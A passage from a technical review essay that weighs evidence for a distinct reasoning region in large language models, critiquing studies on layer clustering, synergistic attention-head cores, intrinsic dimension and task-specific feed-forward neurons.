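| Simulated updates | Keep the measured length of each layer's update but randomise its direction | Blocks that come from accumulation and uneven update sizes | Real updates may be partly aligned for reasons unrelated to function |
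| Clustering the updates | Compare what each layer adds, not the running sum | Accumulation, since unrelated updates have a similarity near 0 | Layers that do successive steps of one job may add very different vectors |

Labatie (2018) analysed residual networks before training and found that their residual connections make the signal's statistics change as a power of depth rather than exponentially. The random-update formula is also a power law. Labatie studied simpler networks than transformers, but the result suggests that the signal in an untrained transformer should drift smoothly across layers, without steps.

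Simulated updates are a tougher test, but random directions may not be the right comparison. *Residual Alignment* reports that a picture's successive representations in trained image networks are evenly spaced, so one layer's update may be related to the next. A fair simulation would have to match both the lengths of real updates and the angles between them.

Nicolini recommends centering the data because raw cosine similarity can mostly reflect a component that every token shares at a given layer. Subtracting the average removes that component, but centering is not enough because the parts of the updates that vary from token to token still accumulate. In the random example, the similarity would still be √(a/b).

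Modularity's built-in comparison with a randomly rewired network isn't enough either. Rewiring treats the links as independent, but Petersen and Sporns warn that two nodes that both resemble a third tend to resemble each other. Noise causes a related problem in brain research, where it can make standard null models misrepresent the structure of correlation matrices, according to *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026).

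Measuring how quickly the similarities change avoids part of the problem. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) gives each pair of adjacent layers a transition score, the distance between their rows in the CKA matrix, and treats large peaks as borders between compartments. Van Essen and Glasser prefer a similar approach for the cortex. When the score is computed from the cosines of a random 80-layer stack, it falls steadily from about 0.25 at layer 10 to 0.09 at layer 40. A clear peak in the middle of a real model would therefore be evidence of a border, unless a single very large update had caused it.

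The borders should also stay in place when the settings change. Many versions of modularity multiply the term for links expected by chance by a resolution setting, and raising this setting produces more and smaller communities. In Usama and Jung's method, the number of clusters depends on how much they want to shrink the model. To halve the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, they had to form 14 clusters, whether or not the model had 14 natural groups.

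The choice of similarity measure also matters. With the same algorithm and number of clusters, grouping Qwen2.5-7B's layers by cosine similarity gave a perplexity of 35 after compression, while grouping them by CKA gave 49, so the two measures must have produced different groups. Restricting the CKA groups to consecutive layers raised the perplexity to 83, which is mild evidence against assuming that natural groups of layers are consecutive. These results do not bear directly on reasoning, because Usama and Jung did not test the compressed models on maths.

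### The same content in different languages

Ng has a better argument for a distinct middle stage. He compared representations of the same content in different languages, including English, Chinese and Python code. In roughly the first six layers, the representations depended strongly on the language. Between about layers 10 and 50, they were very similar across languages.

This comparison is less exposed to the random-update objection because it is between the model's responses to two texts at the same layer, not between layers. If an English sentence and its Chinese translation are closer together at layer 30 than two unrelated English sentences are, accumulation cannot explain the difference, because all the texts have been through the same 30 layers. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes independent support for the idea from Wu and collaborators,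 who found that a model's initial layers process each input in its own language or format, and that the model then handles different kinds of data in a more general way.

A model can represent the same meaning across languages without reasoning, however. It needs no inference, for example, to represent the meaning that "The cat is asleep" shares with its Chinese translation. Ng's result therefore fits a general-purpose middle stage at least as well as a reasoning area. That stage is also much wider than the seven layers Ng repeated in Qwen2-72B, since about 40 layers share content across languages.

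Brain research suggests a similar reading. In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) used the activations of five small models to predict the brain activity of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The middle layers gave the best predictions in language-related regions. They also combined short and long stretches of context best, which may explain the result. Kean and colleagues found that the brain's language areas contribute little to logical reasoning, so it would be odd to treat a resemblance to those regions as evidence of a reasoning area. Proietti and colleagues also chose how to divide the layers into early, middle and late groups, so their study offers no evidence about where the borders are.

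### Nicolini's graph of repetition results

Nicolini has also proposed a network built from Ng's repetition sweep instead of from similarity. The strength of the link between two layers is the change in the model's score when it runs the block between them twice. Nicolini argues that this network is closer to causal evidence than a similarity matrix, because every link records the effect of changing the model.

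The graph also differs between tasks, whereas an ordinary similarity matrix may not. In Ng's sweep of Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layers 24 to 35 helped with maths, while repeating layers 29 to 34 helped with EQ-Bench, the test of emotional prediction. Nicolini asks whether community detection would recover these two groups, which came from the sweep and not from a clustering algorithm. He also suggests looking for layers that connect communities, which he would expect to find at the borders between the stages that encode the input, reason about it and produce the output. He presents the whole account as a hypothesis to test.

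Even if an algorithm recovered the maths and EQ-Bench bands, they would not show that maths and emotional prediction rely on separate areas, because the EQ-Bench layers all lie inside the maths band. Standard community detection puts each layer in exactly one group, so it cannot represent one band inside another.

The graph also has the sweep's weaknesses. If a few lucky answers produced a patch of good scores, a clustering algorithm would label that patch a community. Ng repeated only unbroken blocks of layers, so the sweep could not have revealed a group of layers that work together but are far apart.

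The meaning of a link in this graph is also unclear. A strong link between layers 24 and 35 reflects a change to all twelve layers from 24 to 35, so it does not show that these two interact. Suppose the only blocks that help start at one of layers 24 to 26 and end at one of layers 33 to 35. The graph would then have strong links between the first three layers and the last three, and none to layers 27 to 32. A clustering algorithm would group the six outer layers and leave out the middle six, although every successful block contained them.

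Similarity clusters and the repetition graph may also agree only because the stream changes slowly across some layers. Nicolini predicts that a block is safest to repeat when its output resembles its normal input, because the layers then receive something close to what they were trained on. Layers on a plateau have this property by definition, so the best blocks to repeat could coincide with a similarity cluster for this reason alone.

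### Do the clusters change with the task?

If a border survives the null models, clustering is reasonable evidence that the model's processing has distinct stages. To link one of those stages to reasoning, researchers would also need to show that the clusters change when the task calls for reasoning, because the same clusters might appear for any text. For example, they could cluster the layers of Qwen3.5-27B separately on maths problems and on social situations, then check whether the groups match the layers that helped each task in Ng's sweep.

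*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) is evidence for the opposite conclusion. It uses CKA to find the layers where a model's representations change abruptly, which it calls "data-oblivious" because they do not depend on the particular data. Fine-tuning also changes these layers most easily. If the borders these layers mark stay in the same place whatever the model is processing, they separate general stages.

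Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, make the strongest case for a connection with reasoning. They compared six base models with versions of the same models that had further training in reasoning. For each model, they built a CKA matrix from 87 maths problems and reduced it to a gradient, which gives each layer a coordinate so that layers with similar links to the rest of the model have similar coordinates. The method comes from research that describes the cortex in terms of gradual changes. They then calculated how far each layer had moved:

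|Δ(l)| = |g(l, reasoning model) − g(l, base model)|

This design reduces much of the random-update problem because both models contain the drift that depth produces, so it largely cancels out. The overall gradients stayed similar, but in each pair of models some neighbouring layers had moved more than the rest. The spans that Lee and colleagues selected covered 15–35% of the layers. Whether a layer was selected had almost no correlation with how much its weights had changed.

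The selection rule guaranteed that every span would be unbroken, because Lee and colleagues took the longest run of layers in which the smoothed movement was at least 70% of its peak, subject to a minimum width. For the Llama model, this rule selected 15 of the 32 layers. They considered that too many, so they raised the threshold to 85% and got layers 15 to 22.

To test whether the spans matter, the researchers copied the weights in each span from the reasoning model into the same layers of a third version tuned to follow instructions. Without further training, accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of AIME, a difficult school maths competition. On 413 related problems not used to choose the spans, five of the six models improved. The models kept 91.9% of their earlier correct answers, compared with 82.2% after transplants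 of the same width that did not overlap the span. Factual recall improved in some models and worsened in others.

Unlike the other clustering studies discussed here, these experiments tie a change in the layers' organisation to a change in ability. But the comparison with other locations is partly unfair, because those locations include the ends of the stack, where transplants can be very harmful. When Lee and colleagues transplanted layers into a medical model, transplants at early positions reduced accuracy in both maths and medicine, and transplants in the last eight layers sharply reduced it in medicine. The spans also beat transplants of the same width at positions chosen by two other measures of change, which is harder to explain by location alone.

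The training of another model, OLMo 3 7B, suggests that the span accounts for only part of what the model learned. The pattern in layers 8 to 14 developed over the first 12,000 training steps, and maths accuracy rose along with it. After that the pattern hardly changed, but AIME scores rose by another 13 to 18 points.

The location also depends heavily on the choice of maths problems. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with AIME problems from two years of the competition, the new span overlapped the original in only two of the six models for one year and in none for the other. The AIME spans were less effective than the original ones, even on AIME problems. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method may work best on problems a model can already solve. That is plausible, but a reasoning area should not move to different layers when the maths gets harder.

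Finally, the method finds similar spans for skills other than maths. In a version of Llama specialised for medicine, it selected layers 13 to 18, four of which are also in the reasoning span of the matching Llama model. Copying the medical weights in those layers into the general model raised its score on medical exam questions by 6.4 points. Yet replacing the same layers in the medical model with the general model's weights did not lower its score, so the medical model did not depend on its own weights there. Lee and colleagues did not run this reverse test on their reasoning models. Their results therefore show that the weights in the span can improve maths in another model, but not whether the reasoning models need them.

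## Do interactions between attention heads mark out a reasoning core?

Clustering shows which layers have similar contents, but reasoning largely consists of combining information. Some researchers therefore look for where attention heads combine information with one another. They find a core in the middle layers, and damaging it hurts performance on maths. But this core looks more like a stage that all kinds of text pass through than an area for reasoning. The score that defines it can also be high for two heads that don't interact.

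### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose A and B are two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Seeing A alone tells you nothing about the result, because B is still equally likely to make it 0 or 1, and the same is true of seeing B alone. Seeing both tells you the result, which is one bit of information. This bit is synergy, information that two components give only when observed together.

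Now suppose B is a copy of A and the result is also a copy of A. Either input gives you the whole bit and the other adds nothing, which is called redundancy. Information can also be unique to one input.

Partial information decomposition splits what A and B together tell you about a result Y into these parts:

I(Y; A, B) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

The information A alone provides about Y, I(Y; A), is the redundancy plus the part unique to A, and the same holds for B. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(Y; A) and I(Y; B). Synergy is then the information the two inputs together provide beyond what the more informative one provides alone.

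| Result | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, when B is a copy of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if A and B are both 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| The list (A, B) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows match intuition, but the answer in the third depends on the rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, get 0.31 bits of synergy for the same case instead of 0.50. They use a stricter definition, which counts only what someone could disclose without revealing anything about either input. In the last row, the two inputs are unrelated and the result lists them, so all the information should be unique, but the table's rule gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy.

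### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this idea to attention heads, following a method neuroscientists had used on brain scans. They gave each model 60 short prompts and had it generate 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

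They then analysed the heads in pairs using integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to pairs that change over time. The sources are the two heads' output sizes at one token, and the targets are their output sizes at the next. The information that the sources carry about the targets splits into 16 parts, because it can be redundant, synergistic, unique to one head or unique to the other at the first token, and any of these four at the second. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues kept two of the parts, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners and all the prompts, ranked the heads on each score, and subtracted one rank from the other.

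In measurements of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern in measurements of its experts instead of its heads. Experts are alternative feed-forward parts, of which the model uses only a few for each token. The rank forms an upside-down U when plotted against depth.

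The pattern depends on training. In the earliest of the many training snapshots published for the model Pythia-1B, the ranks look random. The upside-down U appears gradually and then stabilises. The transformer's design therefore can't be the whole explanation, a possibility that most clustering studies haven't ruled out.

But the procedure doesn't single out reasoning. Only ten of the 60 prompts involve numbers, and those are easy, such as taking 5 apples from 15. The others ask the model to correct grammar, label parts of speech, answer common-sense questions, invent things such as a sport for Mars, or write about people's feelings. Because the scores are averaged over all 60 prompts, the core is the set of heads that look synergistic for text in general.

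### Damaging and training the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next switched off heads one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order, and measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. They always gave the damaged model the intact model's text, so errors could not accumulate as they do in a written solution. In all four models tested, removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads in random order. The prompts were again general, so this suggests that the core matters for most kinds of text.

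They tested reasoning with MATH, a set of competition math problems. They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads, or a random selection. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the synergistic heads and least when it was in the redundant ones.

As Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues point out, part of this follows from the definition of redundancy. If several heads carry the same information, damaging one should do little harm, whatever the information is for. Their experiment did not include a task that is as hard as MATH but needs no reasoning, so it supports the claim that the core is necessary for reasoning, but not the claim that it is selective for reasoning.

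They also tried to improve a model by training its core. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems while updating only half of its heads: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half, or a random half. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the best MATH scores, with a Hedges' g of about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half. With supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, scores did not differ significantly between the three choices.

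Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Each group here had five training runs. If runs of the same kind typically differ by half a point, a g of 5 means a gap of only 2.5 points. This value therefore shows that the advantage was consistent across runs, but it doesn't show that the advantage was large.

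Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that reinforcement learning teaches models to generalise, whereas supervised training mostly makes them memorise, which any part of the network can do. This is plausible, but with five runs per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference under supervised training. It is also unclear whether synergy or depth caused the difference under reinforcement learning. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the experiment largely compares training the middle layers with training the early and late ones. A fairer comparison would match each synergistic head with a less synergistic one from the same layer.

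By contrast, in the experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B described earlier, reinforcement learning improved the model's maths more when the middle third of its layers was frozen than when all layers were trained. The two experiments differ in many ways, including that one updated whole layers and the other only attention heads. Still, it would be premature to conclude that reinforcement learning generally works through the middle layers.

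### What a pairwise score can miss

Riedl and Rosas set out several limits of the method, even though Rosas is one of the researchers behind the synergistic core. They accept the core as real and important for tasks that require integration. But they point out that the evidence covers only pairs, and that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables because the number of terms grows so fast.

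A pairwise score can miss synergy altogether. For example, suppose three independent inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two inputs give no information about the result, but all three determine it. A circuit of three heads that worked like this would contribute nothing to a pairwise score.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measured triples of heads in the first layers of models including the older GPT-2 and BERT, and found that every triple was redundant. This agrees with Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that early layers are redundant, but it doesn't show what triples do in the middle of a model.

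The opposite error may be more serious. Suppose two heads are unrelated, but each one's output size changes slowly, so that its size at one token gives *a* bits of information about its own size at the next. This resembles the last row of the table, where unrelated inputs appear to have synergy. Applying the same minimum rule to all 16 parts gives a lasting redundancy of 0 and a lasting synergy of 2*a*, so these two unrelated heads would look like ideal members of the core.

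The upside-down U could therefore mean that heads in the middle layers behave more differently from one another than heads at the ends do. Training could produce this variety, which would explain why the upside-down U is missing from the early snapshots of Pythia-1B. Damaging distinctive heads would also do more harm, because no other head duplicates their function. Pairing one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt would test this explanation. The shuffle preserves each head's pattern over time but removes any interaction between heads, so any synergy that remained could not come from interaction. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffled comparisons of this kind.

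The analysis also records only the length of the vector each head produces, so it could not distinguish a head that writes 102 into the residual stream from one that writes 98 if their vectors had the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that vector length is a simplification and that they left out the feed-forward parts of ordinary models. Another difficulty is that the score relates one token to the next, whereas the band hypothesis is about a single forward pass.

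Riedl and Rosas conjecture that models trained to reason in writing will show less synergy per forward pass than standard models, because they spread the work over many tokens. If that is right, a highly synergistic core would not indicate strong reasoning.

### Several kinds of evidence at once

Zhang and colleagues come closest to making the kind of case that neuroscientists make for a brain area. They used nearly the same synergy score on five models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B) and combined it with four other kinds of evidence. An earlier version of their paper, *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), calls the core "the physical entity of abstract reasoning", a much stronger claim than the revised paper's wording, "preferentially formed".

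Two of the tests look for abstract rules using made-up word patterns. The pattern ABBA becomes "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another, and the two vocabularies share no words. If a layer represents the two sequences similarly, the likely reason is their shared pattern. One test measures this similarity with CKA. The other trains a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the stream, then tests it on the other vocabulary.

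| Evidence | Data | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between heads | 10 GSM8K questions | In Qwen3-8B, combining heads dominate layers 11–23 | Very few questions, and a score that unrelated heads can raise |
| Intrinsic dimension | 50 GSM8K questions, up to 30 tokens each | Lower in inner layers | Other researchers find a rise |
| Similarity across vocabularies | 300 sequences per vocabulary | Higher in inner layers | Some patterns are longer than others |
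| Pattern classifiers | 120 sequences per vocabulary | More accurate in inner layers | A model may not use what a classifier can read |
| Removing heads and layers | GSM8K accuracy and changes in later layers | Inner components matter more | No equally hard task without reasoning |

The classifiers are the best designed of these tests. They use what each layer adds, which avoids much of the accumulation that affects clustering, and they are tested on words they were not trained on. A second set of classifiers, trained to identify the last visible word, did not show the same rise in the inner layers, so it is unlikely that those layers simply hold more information of every kind.

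The similarity test has a flaw that does not affect the classifiers. Half of its six patterns have three words and half have four, so activations from two layers could match across vocabularies partly because the model encodes sequence length. Recognising which words repeat is also a very small part of reasoning, and a model could do it by matching identical words without inferring anything.

In the removal test, Zhang and colleagues deleted heads cumulatively, leaving the first and last layers alone. Removing the combining heads first always reduced GSM8K accuracy more than removing the preserving heads first, and usually more than removing random heads. This is good evidence that the score identifies useful heads. But the models wrote out their solutions, so general damage could have built up over many tokens.

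The whole comparison rests on only ten questions, which Zhang and colleagues used to score the pairs of heads in Qwen3-8B. The model has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads, which form 662,976 pairs. Averaging over a head's partners smooths out some noise, but the scores all share any peculiarity of those ten questions. A second map from ten new questions would show how stable the core is.

Convergent evidence also requires different methods to find the same borders. Here the curves share only a peak somewhere away from the first and last layers. In Llama, combining and preserving heads alternate through the middle layers. In Gemma the pattern is broad and noisy, and in Qwen3-4B the region starts early. Zhang and colleagues respond that their hypothesis requires an interior stage, but not an unbroken or centred one. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but it drops two of the five claims that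 make up the band hypothesis. It is also hard to refute, because almost any interior peak would count in its favour, even though a general-purpose middle stage would produce one too.

One result in the earlier version seems to link the core to reasoning. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, the two kinds of head are mixed, while on the harder ARC-Challenge they form separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division appears only when a task is hard enough to need it. Yet Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a core with prompts much easier than either test. The two sets of questions also differ in both difficulty and how much reasoning they need, so the contrast cannot establish that the core is selective for reasoning.

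### Does the middle of a model expand or compress?

The evidence from intrinsic dimension conflicts with earlier work. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. A tangled thread in a room has an intrinsic dimension of about 1, although the room has three dimensions. Estimates rely on the distances between neighbours. A point's 20th nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as its 10th on a line, about 1.41 times as far on a flat sheet, and only about 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions.

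Zhang and colleagues found that the dimension falls in the inner layers while models solve maths problems. They interpret the fall as compression, in which the model discards details of wording and keeps the abstract structure. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a rise instead. They tested five 32-layer models on 50,000 short sequences from each of three collections of ordinary text. In four models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to about layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23.

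The peak was much lower when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and it was absent in untrained models. Around the peak, superficial information such as sentence length faded, while classifiers for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy. Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak is where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. Both groups therefore find abstraction in the middle layers, though Cheng and colleagues find it where the dimension rises and the other group finds it where the dimension falls.

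Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Zhang and colleagues tested its close relative Llama-3.1-8B, so different model families cannot explain the conflict. The texts they used may help explain it. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) also studied models during reasoning tasks and found that the dimension falls with depth. But models with lower dimensions did not consistently reason better, so compression is a poor measure of reasoning.

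The difference in sampling may matter even more. Cheng and colleagues took one point from each of thousands of unrelated sequences. Zhang and colleagues took up to 30 consecutive tokens from each of 50 solutions and looked at each point's 20 nearest neighbours. If a middle layer represents what a problem is about, tokens from the same solution will lie close together, and a point's 20 neighbours could all come from its own solution. The estimate would then describe variation within one solution rather than how the model represents maths problems in general. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but taking one token per problem from many more problems would test it.

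Cheng and colleagues describe a similar disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues, who had linked meaning to a low-dimensional phase, and they also suspect that the choice of method explains it. Cheng and Antonello (2024), whose results favor a rise in dimension, found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that a layer's dimension closely tracks how well the layer predicts people's brain activity as they process language. This again connects the middle layers with understanding language, not with reasoning in particular. Until someone runs both procedures on the same text, a fall in dimension should not count as separate evidence for a reasoning core.

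### A core is not a module

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the heads as a network, with pairwise synergy or redundancy as the strength of each link. They compared the two networks on modularity and on global efficiency, which is high when every node can reach every other by a short route:

E = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ 1/l(i, j)

N is the number of heads and l(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between heads i and j. A direct link of strength w has length 1/w, so stronger links are shorter.

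An example with four heads shows how the two measures differ. If every pair has a link of strength 1, all paths have length 1 and the efficiency is 1. The best modularity is 0, because no division into groups puts more link strength inside the groups than expected by chance. If the heads instead form two pairs, with links of 1 inside each pair and 0.1 between them, efficiency drops to 0.4 and modularity rises to 0.33.

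In every model, the synergy network had the higher efficiency and the redundancy network had the higher modularity. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast, but in their revised paper they call it auxiliary evidence because it depends on how they build and draw the graphs. The contrast depends partly on how researchers put synergy and redundancy on a common scale, because doubling the weight of every link doubles a network's efficiency but leaves its modularity unchanged.

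If the contrast is real, it counts against a specialised reasoning area, which one would expect to form its own module. The synergy network is less modular than the redundancy network, which is concentrated in the early and late layers, where no one expects to find a reasoning area. The synergy network's links are spread widely, which fits a stage that gathers information from many sources for any task.

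The cores described in the human brain also span several regions rather than forming a single bounded area. According to Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, the human synergistic core covers two large networks, the default mode network and the executive control network. Petersen and Sporns describe a core of highly connected regions in the brain's wiring, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, the cingulate cortex and the insula. A model could therefore have a brain-like core without having a brain-like area for reasoning.

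Petersen and Sporns also urge caution about efficiency. Correlated regions may have no direct connection, so they warn against interpreting a path made of correlations as a flow of information. The warning applies at least as strongly to attention heads. Two heads in the same layer can have a strong synergy link, but neither can receive the other's output during the same forward pass. A short path through the synergy network may also run from layer 30 down to layer 5 and back up to layer 20, but information can't follow that route within one pass. High efficiency therefore shows that synergy is widespread among the heads, and only experiments that intervene on the model can show whether those heads pass information to one another.

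## Is the specialised unit a band of layers or a set of neurons within it?

Each layer of a large model has tens of thousands of feed-forward neurons, and different neurons may serve different tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such a division in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on largely different neurons in the same mid-to-late layers. If that is right, a model may need those layers to reason even though the layers as a whole are not specialised for reasoning.

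### Scoring every neuron at once

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), 8 in language, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One arithmetic pair is 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. In a physical pair, a flashlight shines on rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel knife, which reflects it. In a social pair, Ali has just won or just lost a competition, and the answer is how Ali feels.

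Activation patching could show which neurons make the difference between the two answers. But Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, about 2.3 million in all, and patching them one at a time would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from one run on each version of the problem and one backward pass to compute gradients:

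attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and L is how strongly the model prefers the original problem's answer to the alternative's. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with zᵢ. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and L rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if its activation is the same on both problems or has no influence on the answer.

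The method assumes that L changes in a straight line, which is only roughly true, and it can miss neurons that matter only in combination. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that such estimates are better for ranking components than for measuring the size of each effect. Han and colleagues needed only the ranking, because they added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task and kept the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

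### Same layers, different neurons

The overlap between two tasks is the number of top neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either task's set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains share about 6%. Sets chosen at random would share only 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups largely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

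The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations from the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
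|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning accounts for much of the 25.9-point average because it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain comparisons, despite having fewer than half of the tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

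This is still better evidence of selectivity than the layer-removal studies offer. The models gave short answers without written working, so errors had little chance to accumulate. Average accuracy was similar in all four domains, from 81% to 85%, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results. The neurons from other domains also served as a control, because they were equal in number and mostly came from the same layers. Damaging the neurons for either language or formal reasoning largely spares the other domain, which is a double dissociation.

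### Swapped, averaged and silenced neurons

The losses are large partly because the swapped-in activations supply false information. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with two other kinds of ablation, and the losses shrank.

| What replaces the neurons' activations | Language | Formal | Physical | Social | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from the alternative problem | 19.6 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 0.4–3.6 |
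| Their average activations | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.6–0.7 |

The swap could also exaggerate how selective the neurons are. The sums 132 − 129 and 130 − 129 have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles grammar will probably have almost the same activation on both. Swapping one activation for the other then changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to read the sum. Zero and mean ablation don't have this problem, and with them the losses in other domains averaged less than one point. So the selectivity seems real, though the effects are much smaller than the headline figures.

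How specialised the neurons appear also depends on how many the researchers select. When they widened the selection from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, two tasks from the same domain shared about 25% of their selected neurons, and two from different domains shared about 19%. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points in other domains. Han and colleagues interpret this as a specialised core diluted by weaker, less specialised neurons. That fits the results, but it means each domain has a few distinctive neurons rather than a separate system with a clear boundary.

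### Why the neurons appear in late layers

The finding about depth is less secure than the finding that the neurons differ. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so their scores miss any work that earlier layers did at earlier tokens. Attention first has to move the relevant information to the last token, and in the sums that Csordás and colleagues studied, the number tokens mattered until about the middle of the model's layers. The concentration in mid-to-late layers may therefore partly reflect when information reaches the last token.

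Only language neurons appeared in substantial numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the input and later ones reason about the result. But in several language tasks, the two versions of the prompt differ in their last word. For example, the model has to continue "Some customers know these" with "men" and "Some customers know this" with "man". The early layers can respond to that word immediately, whereas in "132 − 129 =" the changed number comes earlier. Scoring neurons at every token would show how much of the depth pattern comes from the position of the changed word.

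### Similar wording and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain also tend to resemble each other on the surface. Social problems mention people and feelings, and most of the physical problems use the same template. To test whether this explained the overlap, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that ranged from shared vocabulary to sentence embeddings (vectors representing a sentence's meaning). None of these groupings matched the domains as well as the grouping by neurons did. Sentence embeddings came closest, with an index of 0.39.

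Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons in a regression that controlled for each of these measures. The effect was much smaller when controlling for sentence embeddings (0.14) than for the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning therefore seems to explain some but not all of the overlap.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Most of the arithmetic problems and many of the programs have numbers as answers, and the emotion problems have words for feelings. Attribution patching identifies neurons that push the model from one answer to another, so some of the top neurons may promote numbers in general without calculating anything. Such neurons wouldn't explain an overlap between arithmetic and logic, because the answers to the logic problems are "yes", "no" or a statement. Giving every task the same two answer options, such as A and B, would help to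 separate calculating from producing an answer.

GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, provided another control. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs, which is below the chance rate of 25% because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times as high as overlap between them, and only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The problems alone therefore do not produce the full pattern. But a model that barely distinguishes the two versions will have few neurons that favour one answer over the other, whatever those neurons do in a better model, so the comparison with GPT-2 cannot rule out an effect of shared answers.

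### Finding units by contrast

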